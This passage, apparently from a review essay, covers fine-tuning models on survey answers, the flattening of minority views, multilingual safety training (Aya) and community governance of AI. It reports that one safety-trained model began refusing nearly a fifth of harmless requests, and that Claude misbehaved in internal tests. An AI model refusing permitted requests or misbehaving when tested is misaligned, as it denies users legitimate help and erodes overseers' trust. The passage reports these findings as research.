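where $h_k$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$. In the earlier invented survey about supporting parents, which split 60–30–10 between "always", "only if in need" and "no", the answer "always" has a distance of (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 2 = 0.25. The other two answers do worse. So even a perfect forecaster would score 0.25 if it could give only one answer, and much of GPT-5.4's remaining distance of 0.270 may be disagreement among people rather than error by the model.

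But the median answer always has the smallest distance, so a model that treated every Jordanian as the median Jordanian would get the best possible score. Such a model may help a user predict how her relatives will react, but a developer shouldn't assume that she shares the median view just because she mentioned where she is from.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers turn each survey record into a training example. The prompt describes a person and asks a survey question, and the target is an answer from the survey. They hope the model will learn how different kinds of people think and apply this to questions outside the training data.

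In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) focused on the people a model represented worst. They defined 63 groups by country (the United States, Slovakia or China), sex, age and education. For each group, they asked three models 100 times how important God was on a scale from 1 to 10.

The Polish model Bielik did worst on five groups of Americans. For example, 37% of the American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education had answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,180 examples of those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, none about religion. The fine-tuning took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

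Bielik's answers moved closer to the survey for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. This is a good result for so little data, especially as the training contained nothing about God. But the training also raised Bielik's answers for other groups. That helped 20 of the 23 Slovak groups, because Slovaks' average answer (6.4) is close to Americans' (6.7). The Chinese average is 2.8, and Bielik's answers got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, with their average distance from the survey rising from 0.17 to 0.25. The five worst-represented groups were now all Chinese and aged 50 or over.

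A developer who checked only the average over all groups outside the training data would have missed the Chinese losses. The Slovak gains partly cancelled them, so the average change was small and not statistically significant.

The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model that had done worst on Chinese groups. After training on 1,003 examples from five of those groups, it moved further from four of them, and the average distance rose by 13.9%. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small or that its earlier preference training made it harder to change, but they can't separate these explanations. Their evaluation also uses only one question, so the pattern might differ on other topics, such as attitudes to work.

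### How a better average can hide a minority

Bielik's errors moved from one country to another. The same thing can happen inside a country. Suppose 100 people rate a duty to support their parents from 1 to 10. A majority of 80 answer 8, and a minority of 20 answer 3. Before fine-tuning, a model answers 6 when the prompt describes a member of the majority and 3 when it describes a member of the minority. Afterwards it answers 8 for everybody (all these numbers are invented):

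| | Majority (80) | Minority (20) | Average answer | Average error per person | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | | 2.0 |
| Model before | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Model after | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The model's average is now 1.0 points from the country's, down from 1.6, and its average error has also fallen. But the model is now 5 points off for every member of the minority, for whom it was exactly right before.

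*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found much the same effect across countries. The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on the answers of 280 people in 14 countries and tested them on other people's answers to the same 31 questions. Every model improved, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The researchers also measured how much answers differed between countries. Real people's answers scored 37.9, while the models' answers scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and between 3.9 and 10.0 afterwards.

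Human respondents used an average of 3.6 different answers to a question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.1 and 1.7. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave "not very much" for every respondent. That answer is next to the most popular one and close to most of the others, so it gets partial credit for almost any answer a person chose.

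Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data didn't restore the differences. It also made all six models worse at representing the Nigerians they served worst. With the full training data, three models got worse at representing those Nigerians, including one that fell from 51.5 to 37.6, and three improved.

Some of this flattening may come from how the researchers read off the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

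$$-\sum_k q_k\ln p_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of training examples with answer $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it. This is lowest when $p_k=q_k$. If the model can't tell two groups apart, it should therefore learn to answer 8 with a probability of 80% and 3 with a probability of 20%. But Zhang, Xu and Zhang always took the model's most likely answer, which would turn that 80–20 split into 100–0.

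### Where the spread disappears

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tests this explanation on two models fine-tuned with DPO, a preference-training method that needs no separate scorer. The training data was 100,000 survey answers from 12 countries, each paired with a description of the respondent's age, religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of each model's answers within a country by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means the model gives the same answer for everyone in that country.

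The larger model, Tulu 3, scored 0.50 when it gave its most likely answer. Sampling answers from its own probabilities raised the score only to 0.51, so this model's probabilities had lost the spread of answers. The result may not carry over to the models in *Aligned but Flattened*, because DPO doesn't have the same ideal solution as ordinary fine-tuning.

Since Tulu 3's developers published versions from several stages of training, Ziaei could also see when the spread disappeared:

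| Stage | Correct answers | Spread in five Western countries | Spread in seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After general preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After fine-tuning on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss in spread came when the developers taught the base model to follow instructions, before anyone used survey data. The loss was also much greater outside the West. The final model kept 87% of the spread in Great Britain and 73% in the United States, but 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Some loss is unavoidable, because people who fit the same description still disagree. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor given only these descriptions would keep about 31% on average. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below that, so the model did not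 capture differences that the descriptions could have helped it predict.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy, but the model still did worse than a method that gives every person their country's most common answer. That method would have been right 63.2% of the time, though it erases all disagreement within each country. On a measure that compares whole distributions of answers, fine-tuning reduced Tulu 3's distance from 0.69 to 0.55, but the original base model was already at 0.52. The base model was worse than the fine-tuned one at predicting a particular person's answer, but about as good at describing the population.

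The fine-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. People in Kenya gave an average answer of 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always. As with the Indian question about military rule, few people would want a chatbot to give advice that matched these answers. But a charity that used the model to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would conclude that there was no problem.

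Restoring the spread has proved hard. Ziaei tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, rewarding each answer according to how many people in the country had given it. In the example with 80 people on one side and 20 on the other, a model that gives the majority answer with probability $p$ earns an average reward of

$$0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p,$$

which is highest when $p=1$. The reward was meant to teach the distribution, but it favours the majority answer every time, and the model's spread fell to 0.21.

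Sending 5% of the questions to a different model that had no survey training worked better. On the data set aside for this test, it raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36, while accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. But adding another model's answers makes the results more varied without necessarily matching minority views to the people who hold them.

A more direct remedy is to train on distributions of answers instead of individual answers. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier work that did this for countries and for demographic and ideological groups. But *DVMap* (2026) reports that religion, income or occupation predicts some values much better than country does. A model that reproduced every national distribution perfectly could therefore still give the wrong answers to poor or devout people.

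### Preference training on local harms

Survey fine-tuning tries to reproduce what people think. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) at Cohere, the company behind the Aya dataset, had a narrower aim in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They tried to stop a model from giving answers that speakers of a language would recognise as harmful. They distinguished global harms, which people recognise almost anywhere, from local harms, which people recognise only if they know a particular culture, history or group. One of their local examples is a Filipino question asking why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an Indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out.

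The researchers built their training data in four steps:

1. Paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and marked each as global or local. They marked 34% as local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.
2. The team took 100 of these prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's Command R+ model write variations on them. This gave 5,457 training prompts.
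3. Command R+ and another Cohere model, Aya 23, each answered every prompt.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better of the two answers.

They trained a smaller version of Aya 23 in six of the languages (all but Serbian and Filipino). In the main experiment, the harmful prompts made up about 15% of the data, and the rest was general requests. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and then used DPO, which minimises

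$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right).$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that GPT-4 preferred and $y_-$ is the other one. The model being trained gives an answer with probability $\pi$, and a frozen copy of it, made before this stage, gives that answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly changes from the frozen copy count.

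At the start the two models are identical, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.41 with $\beta=0.5$. The loss is the same whether or not a Hindi speaker would have made the same choice as GPT-4.

### What the Aya experiment found

On the English prompts and their translations, the trained model gave 54.7% fewer harmful answers than the base model. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers better than the base model's for 71% of general requests. Fine-tuning without DPO reduced harmful answers slightly more (56.6%) but did slightly worse on general requests (67.4%). The better general answers probably came from the 85% of the data unrelated to harm. The trained model was worse at translation than the base model.

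Harmful answers to the speakers' original prompts fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi, but by only 32% in French, where answers to local prompts became more harmful. The researchers couldn't explain this.

They then trained separate models on only global harms and only local ones. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 considered harmful, with the reduction from the base model in brackets:

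| Prompts used in training | Tested on local harms | Tested on global harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% (−59.3%) | 12.2% (−66.2%) |
| Local only | 7.6% (−71.1%) | 8.0% (−77.8%) |
| Both | 10.6% (−59.7%) | 12.9% (−64.3%) |

In the paper, training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, from roughly 36% for the base model to 8.0%. Training only on global harms reduced them by 66.2%, to 12.2%. The paper's summary says that local training won "by a margin of 11.6%", which is the difference in percentage points between the two reductions. The local-only model gave about a third fewer harmful answers than the global-only one.

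This result is encouraging for communities because it suggests that examples of harm to one group can make a model safer for everyone. It isn't clear why this happened. Local prompts may be more varied, or they may make the model rely less on obvious words such as "bomb". Without DPO, the local-only model also did better than the global-only one, but by a smaller margin of 4.7 percentage points. The results don't show how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the training. Adding global prompts to local ones also made the model worse on both tests, which is odd.

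### People wrote the prompts, but GPT-4 judged the answers

Native speakers had real influence over which requests counted as harmful, but none over which answer the model should learn to prefer. GPT-4 made that choice, comparing answers from two Cohere models. For the question about the Badjao, one model might refuse to answer and the other might explain how the Badjao came to be excluded from schools. A Badjao reader could easily prefer the explanation, or object to how it described her people, but the training data records only GPT-4's choice. If both Cohere models missed the insult, GPT-4 had no good answer to choose.

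GPT-4 also graded the trained models, so they could have learned to satisfy GPT-4 without becoming much safer. To check this, the researchers asked paid native speakers to judge a sample of the answers:

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned only | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

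Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between speakers and GPT-4 as high. Speakers ranked the three models in the same order as GPT-4, and by their judgements the final model gave 46% fewer harmful answers than the base. But speakers found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did in every model. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have thought that one answer in seven was harmful, when speakers thought nearly one in three was.

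Human judgements for the training data might not have been very expensive. If the 5,457 pairs were split evenly among six languages, each would have about 910. At two minutes per pair, one person could judge one language's pairs in roughly 30 hours, for $450 to $870 at the rates Re3Culture paid. Having several people judge each pair would cost more but would also show where speakers disagree.

*CARE* (2025) shows that this is practical for larger languages. It trained models on native speakers' ratings of answers to questions about their own cultures. It also found a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's ratings and the speakers', so newer judges may be better than the one used for Aya. But a correlation shows only that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can be high even if the model consistently misses half of the harm.

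### What later work has confirmed and changed

By October 2026, similar training had reached many more languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generated harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones, putting local groups, organisations and events into some of them. They then fine-tuned several models and applied DPO. These are the results on a separate multilingual test, along with a test of school mathematics:

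| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The models also improved nearly as much in languages that weren't in the training data as in those that were. This supports the Aya experiment's finding that safety training in several languages can improve results in one language without making them worse in another. Before this training, all four models gave harmful answers to Aya's own prompts less than 3% of the time, so the 2024 test is now too easy to show much.

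In the later results, all four models got worse at mathematics, and Olmo began refusing almost a fifth of harmless requests. That refusal rate may be somewhat overstated, since human reviewers agreed that a prompt was harmless only 65% of the time. Neuwinger and colleagues also mixed translated prompts with a much smaller number of localised ones, so their main results don't test the finding that local examples work best.

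Safety training seems to transfer less well to other languages when developers train only in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared how models represent harmful prompts. Literal and culturally localised prompts in the same low-resource language had similar representations, but neither was closely related to the patterns the models had learned for harm in English. The evidence is correlational, but it gives a plausible reason why models trained for safety in English fail to catch harmful requests in other languages.

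Communities had even less say in this newer work than in the Aya experiment. Software generated the localised prompts and the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models judged them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes research in which a smaller GPT-OSS model gave unsafe advice in Hausa and even recommended toxic products. The larger models used as judges may well be better, but a developer would need Hausa speakers to check.

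### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Measured gain | Measured loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country prompting (Wedgwood and colleagues) | Only the country's name, plus a survey to check the result | Answers 6% to 21% closer to the survey with the prediction prompt | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning on the worst-served groups (Czolgowski and Iyasele) | 1,003 to 1,180 examples | 16.8% closer for one model; 13.9% further away for the other | Not measured directly, but 20 of 23 Chinese groups lost accuracy |
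| Fine-tuning on many countries (Zhang, Xu and Zhang) | 24,324 examples from 280 people | 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100 | Differences between countries fell to 3.9–10.0, against 37.9 for people |
| DPO on many countries (Ziaei) | 100,000 survey answers | 8.2 percentage points more correct answers | Spread fell from 64% to 50% of the human level, and to 11% for Nigeria |
| Preference training on harms (Aakanksha and colleagues) | 100 seed prompts per language, expanded by a model | 54.7% fewer harmful answers | Not measured |

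The gains in the third column aren't on a common scale, so the table can't show which method is best overall, but it does show that the choice depends on a community's resources. Survey fine-tuning requires survey data, and national surveys include few or no speakers of most small languages. A group like Vavanagi's reviewers could write a hundred harmful prompts in a few days, but they would still need a model that can answer in their language.

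The methods also differ in how easily someone can undo a mistake. A user who dislikes the effect of a country prompt can delete the prompt, but fine-tuning changes the answers the model gives to everyone who uses that version, including people like the elderly Chinese respondents, whose own answers were not in Bielik's training data.

Training against harm could also reduce diversity, which nobody measured in the Aya experiment. If speakers disagree about whether a joke about a neighbouring region is an insult, a model trained on one verdict will treat the joke the same way for all of them. Refusing clearly abusive requests takes little away from a community's range of views, but many local harms are less clear, and a single judge, human or machine, has the most influence in those cases.

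## What say should communities have over a global model?

So far, developers have nearly always decided how to adjust a model. How much of that decision a community could take over depends partly on how engineers build the system.

### Four arrangements

A developer who wants to serve people with different values has four main options:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main cost | What would count as failure |
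|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled preferences | The developer, by recruiting annotators and weighting their votes | One round of data collection and training | The same people lose on question after question |
| One steerable model | Users or communities, within the developer's limits | Testing every perspective on offer | The model gives a stereotype of the perspective |
| A large model advised by small community models | Whoever picks the texts for the small models and sets their weights | A small model per community, and more computing for each answer | The large model ignores or distorts the advice |
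| Separate local models | Each model's owner | Training, testing, hosting and staff for every model | The model is so weak that local people use another one |

Pooling is the cheapest option. Losing one vote isn't a failure, because any single answer will disappoint somebody, but losing nearly every vote is.

Steering moves some of the choice to the user. One reason OpenAI gives for allowing it is that training its models to obey only instructions that fitted the company's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that includes local curricula. Under the company's rules, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. That rule is fairly clear for a history lesson, but less so for the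 daughter who asks whether she must support an abusive father, because the answer isn't a fact and OpenAI also wants its models to reflect local norms.

The third arrangement tries to combine a large model's abilities with the outlooks of smaller ones. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, fine-tuned six copies of a small Mistral model on news or social media posts with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. When a user asks a question, the small models write comments, and the large model uses them in one of three ways:

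- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it answers once for each comment, and the system averages the results.

The average is

$$P(y)=\sum_i w_i\,P(y\mid m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the comment from small model $i$, $P(y\mid m_i)$ is the chance that the large model gives answer $y$ after reading it, and $w_i$ is that community's weight. Suppose a village model's comment leads to "yes, children must support their parents" 80% of the time, and a city model's comment leads to it 20% of the time. With equal weights, the system says yes 50% of the time. If the villages have 90% of the weight, it says yes 74% of the time. As in a weighted vote, the weights can decide the answer.

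Adding a community means training one more small model, without retraining the large one. The method works with commercial models whose parameters are secret, although the averaging requires answer probabilities that some companies don't provide. Feng and colleagues report that the method increased the share of relevant values covered in answers by an average of 68.5%. ChatGPT also became slightly better at predicting American social groups' most common survey answers (56.4% correct, up from 53.1%). Across the tests, the gains were largest for political parties, as one would expect, since the small models were trained on partisan text.

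The method did worse on health. Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, tested seven large models on health dilemmas and found that six of them covered fewer values with the small models' advice than without it. ChatGPT's coverage fell from 26.7% to 18.1%. Training on partisan news probably did little to prepare the small models for questions such as whether a family should tell a dying relative the diagnosis.

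Their alternative uses no community models. For each dilemma, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generates six characters, such as a "Public Health Steward" with a duty to reduce harm to the population, and another model writes what each would say. Five of the seven models covered more values with this advice than without it. The method also avoids the expense of training community models. But no community supplies the advice, so a model can score better on pluralism while real communities have no influence on it. Communities had little influence on the original version either, because Feng and colleagues chose the texts.

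Separate models offer the most local control, and building on an open model makes them cheaper. Current AI, an international partnership, built a chatbot called Alpha Chat on the Swiss model Apertus in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Current AI and its partners run Alpha Chat themselves and didn't need the Swiss team's permission, but that team had already shaped the underlying model's behaviour. Current AI is also raising $2.5 billion over five years, far beyond the means of most language communities.

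### The case for decentralised alignment

Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that communities should control alignment themselves, at least for some uses. They start from a 2022 concession by OpenAI's own researchers that no single system can match everyone's preferences. A developer therefore has to choose a particular group to align a model with. This choice determines which of the many views online the model will repeat to a huge audience and which it will suppress. The developer still makes this choice even if it collects more opinions.

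Peter and Devlin's best evidence comes from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model. The public's principles overlapped little with the company's own, but Anthropic adopted only one of them in its next models. Peter and Devlin also classify PRISM, STELA and the Aya safety experiment as consultation, because participants gave their views but had no power over the final model.

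They want some decisions made locally and others made jointly, and they illustrate each with an imagined product. In a video game, each community could train a small add-on that controls how characters from that community speak. The community would license the add-on to the game studio and could withdraw it if it disliked a storyline, and members who disagreed could make their own. For a chatbot that informs voters, they prefer one system that parties, citizens and independent monitors design together, because separate party chatbots could polarise the electorate.

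The add-on would use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the base model's parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. For a square block of parameters $W$, the corrected block is

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. A studio can remove this small add-on without retraining the base model. If a community hands over recordings for training instead, their influence on the trained model is hard to undo. But a studio could secretly keep a copy of the add-on, or train another model on dialogue produced with it.

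The video game is an easy case because different games can portray the same community differently. When someone asks a general chatbot about supporting parents, there is no storyline to show whose add-on it should use. The user may belong to several communities, or want to get away from one.

Critics in 2026 made similar complaints about consultation. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, reviewed attempts to include culture in language technology and found that many changed a system's data or output but left questions of power and governance unresolved. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes having a voice from having a decision right. People who are consulted can speak, and people who take part in co-design can influence the categories a system uses. A decision right is stronger because it might let a community stop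 a release, appeal to a named person who has to respond, or require a review before a decision goes ahead.

One of Mushkani's own projects illustrates the difference. In a two-year process with 30 community organisations, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging images of public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including comfort and safety. The project then collected 37,710 image comparisons. Many judgements were neutral, but the training method required a winner and a loser, which the team determined by majority vote. So participants helped define comfort, but a judgement that two images were equally comfortable probably had little effect on the model.

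### Powers a community could hold

A community could have decision rights over some parts of a model and not others. Six powers seem most important:

- **Choosing test questions** determines which faults a developer looks for. If no question mentions the Badjao, a test won't find insults to them.
- **Judging answers** determines what counts as a good result. Annotators often have less of this power than it seems, because, as Ziems and colleagues note, managers or clients usually choose which values to prioritise.
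- **Setting terms for data** gives a community leverage while a developer still needs its data. A company that has already scraped enough text can ignore the offer.
- **Vetoing a use** lets a community refuse, for example, a synthetic elder who gives advice in her dialect.
- **Sharing income** returns part of the benefit to speakers, but doesn't give them any control over what the model says.
- **Correcting the model after release** covers faults that nobody anticipated. It requires someone at the company to have a duty to respond.

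OpenAI has gone furthest in asking the public to judge a model's answers. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts, explained their choices, and could write their own criteria for a good answer. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a language model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

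OpenAI, not the participants, decided what to do about those gaps. It had selected the prompts, and its staff and software turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The company acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and that it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. This was an early experiment, and OpenAI published the data so that others could interpret the disagreements differently.

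Anthropic has also consulted scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. The company hopes these discussions "might inform" Claude's values and the behaviour it tests. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led to an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude then misbehaved less in several internal tests, but the researchers don't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The scholars' idea influenced the research, but Anthropic decided whether to try it. The company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

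Anthropic keeps final authority over Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from Claude, and takes precedence over its other guidance. It tells Claude to give weight to instructions from users and from operators, the businesses and other developers that build products on the model. A community can therefore gain some influence by becoming a customer, but gains none just because Claude speaks its language.

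| Power | A language project where speakers have it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing test questions | Te Hiku's specialists check the local dialect | Company selected the prompts | Outside groups may influence the choice |
| Judging answers | Vavanagi's reviewers approve translations | Public ranks answers; company decides what to change | None announced |
| Setting terms for data | DhoNam's contributors chose its licence | None announced | None announced |
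| Vetoing a use | Te Hiku can refuse access to its tools | Company sets the prohibitions | Company sets the prohibitions |
| Sharing income | Esethu's contract puts fees into new African-language data | None announced | Some company shares go to a public benefit fund, with no community entitlement |
| Correcting the model | Te Hiku held back and fixed a faulty version | Public gives feedback; company decides | Company revises the constitution |

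None of these documents gives a language community the power to make binding decisions about either company's general model. Other large developers may give communities more say, but these two have published unusually detailed accounts of how they want their models to behave.

### The case for central control

Some rules work only if they apply everywhere. Suppose 100 communities could each decide whether a model may help someone build a biological weapon, and each had an independent 1% chance of allowing it. The chance that at least one would allow it is

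$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%,$$

and the weapon could then harm people in all the others. OpenAI applies its bans on helping with such weapons, persecution and mass surveillance to every deployment, including those it builds with governments. This is a good argument for central enforcement when harm crosses borders. It has little bearing on whether a chatbot should address a grandmother formally. Nor does it show that the company enforcing a rule should also write it.

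Small groups also lack staff, computing power and time. Peter and Devlin accept this and say communities would need considerable investment in infrastructure before they could train their own add-ons. Even a veto takes work, because somebody has to read the requests. Te Hiku already can't answer everyone who asks about its licence. Mushkani says repeated consultation can become a burden, especially when it is unpaid.

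Some powers are cheap enough for a developer to fund, however. If three speakers each judged 100 answers before every release, at two minutes per answer, this would take 10 hours per language. At the rates Re3Culture paid, judging six releases a year would cost $900 to $1,710 per language, or less than $2 million for 1,000 languages. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford this. Finding three qualified and reasonably independent judges in every language would be much harder than paying them.

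Another problem is deciding who speaks for a community. OpenAI offers governments a version of ChatGPT customised to their country's language and culture, so its partner is the state. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports on plans for such a version in the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. One person who worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

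Residents would still have the global ChatGPT, with changes where local law prohibits content. OpenAI's promise not to alter the balance of facts covers products it provides directly to consumers, which might not include a version supplied through G42. That version could produce excellent Emirati Arabic and still represent the government better than it represents the people who live there. The same worry applies on a smaller scale to any association or council that claims to speak for a language's users.

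### When the local majority is against you

The hardest objection to local control is that it can give a majority more power over local minorities. A gay teenager in a town where most people think homosexuality is wrong might ask a chatbot whether there is something wrong with him. If the developer has trained it to match local opinion, it will probably say yes. Decentralisation would then have moved power from a distant company to the people he is most afraid of. He can't easily leave the town, and the chatbot may have been his only way to ask in private.

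Neither pooling everyone's preferences nor leaving the choice to each country reliably protects a minority. Which is safer depends on where the minority's opponents are. Suppose three countries of equal size vote on whether a chatbot should treat gay and straight users equally, and support is 90%, 70% and 20%. Pooled support is 60%, so the chatbot treats them equally everywhere, whereas local control would allow discrimination in the third country. If support were 70%, 40% and 20%, pooled support would be about 43%. Pooling would then allow discrimination everywhere, while local control would protect gay users in the first country.

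Part of the answer is to separate describing an opinion from endorsing it. It makes sense for a model to match survey results when it describes what people think, but not when it gives advice. The charity planning a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya needs to know how many people excuse wife-beating, but a Kenyan woman who asks whether her husband may hit her needs an answer that doesn't depend on that number. The teenager may need both kinds of help. An accurate account of local attitudes could help him decide whom to tell, as long as the chatbot doesn't present those attitudes as a judgement on him.

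This distinction has limits. Telling someone that "most people here disapprove" can discourage them even if it is accurate. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model may present a country's dominant norm while overlooking substantial disagreement inside the country. And a model that makes decisions can't just describe opinion. If a landlord uses one to choose tenants, the model will either treat a gay couple equally or discriminate against them.

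Another answer is to let individuals override their community's settings. The teenager could then switch to the global version, if he knows it exists and his school or phone company hasn't blocked it. A minority could also have its own test questions and right of appeal, instead of relying on the council that represents the majority. Both measures help, but neither protects someone the user is talking about, such as the couple applying for the flat.

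### A common floor of rights

Most defenders of local control therefore accept some limits that no local majority can remove. In its red lines, OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" and forbids using its models for persecution or targeted exclusion. Peter and Devlin reject the view that every moral belief is equally valid in its own context, because people can use that view to justify oppression in the name of culture. They would deny a platform to communities that advocate violence against others. Mushkani would exclude claims that deny other people equal standing or erase their legal rights.

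But the choice of floor is also a contested value choice. People who agree that everyone has rights disagree about whether these include changing one's religion or marrying someone of the same sex. If a company enforces its own list of rights, the same few people could again decide what everyone else's model may say, which is the problem decentralisation was meant to solve. They could also add to the list until communities controlled little more than minor matters.

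Setting no floor is also a value choice, because it lets each majority decide how to treat its minorities. A developer therefore can't avoid choosing, but it can make its choice easier to challenge. Mushkani proposes that whoever sets a limit should name the claim it excludes, give the reason, record who decided, preserve dissent where that is safe, and offer a way to appeal. This proposal is part of a framework that still needs testing. It would also work better if someone outside the company heard the appeals, since under the process in *Collective alignment*, OpenAI receives the objections to its own rules.

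A narrow set of minimum protections is easier to defend than a broad one. Protecting people from violence, and protecting their ability to disagree or leave, rules out some local preferences but leaves people able to argue about the rest. These protections would stop a chatbot from telling the daughter that her father was entitled to beat her. Communities, and the people within them, could still reasonably want different answers about whether she should now pay his rent.
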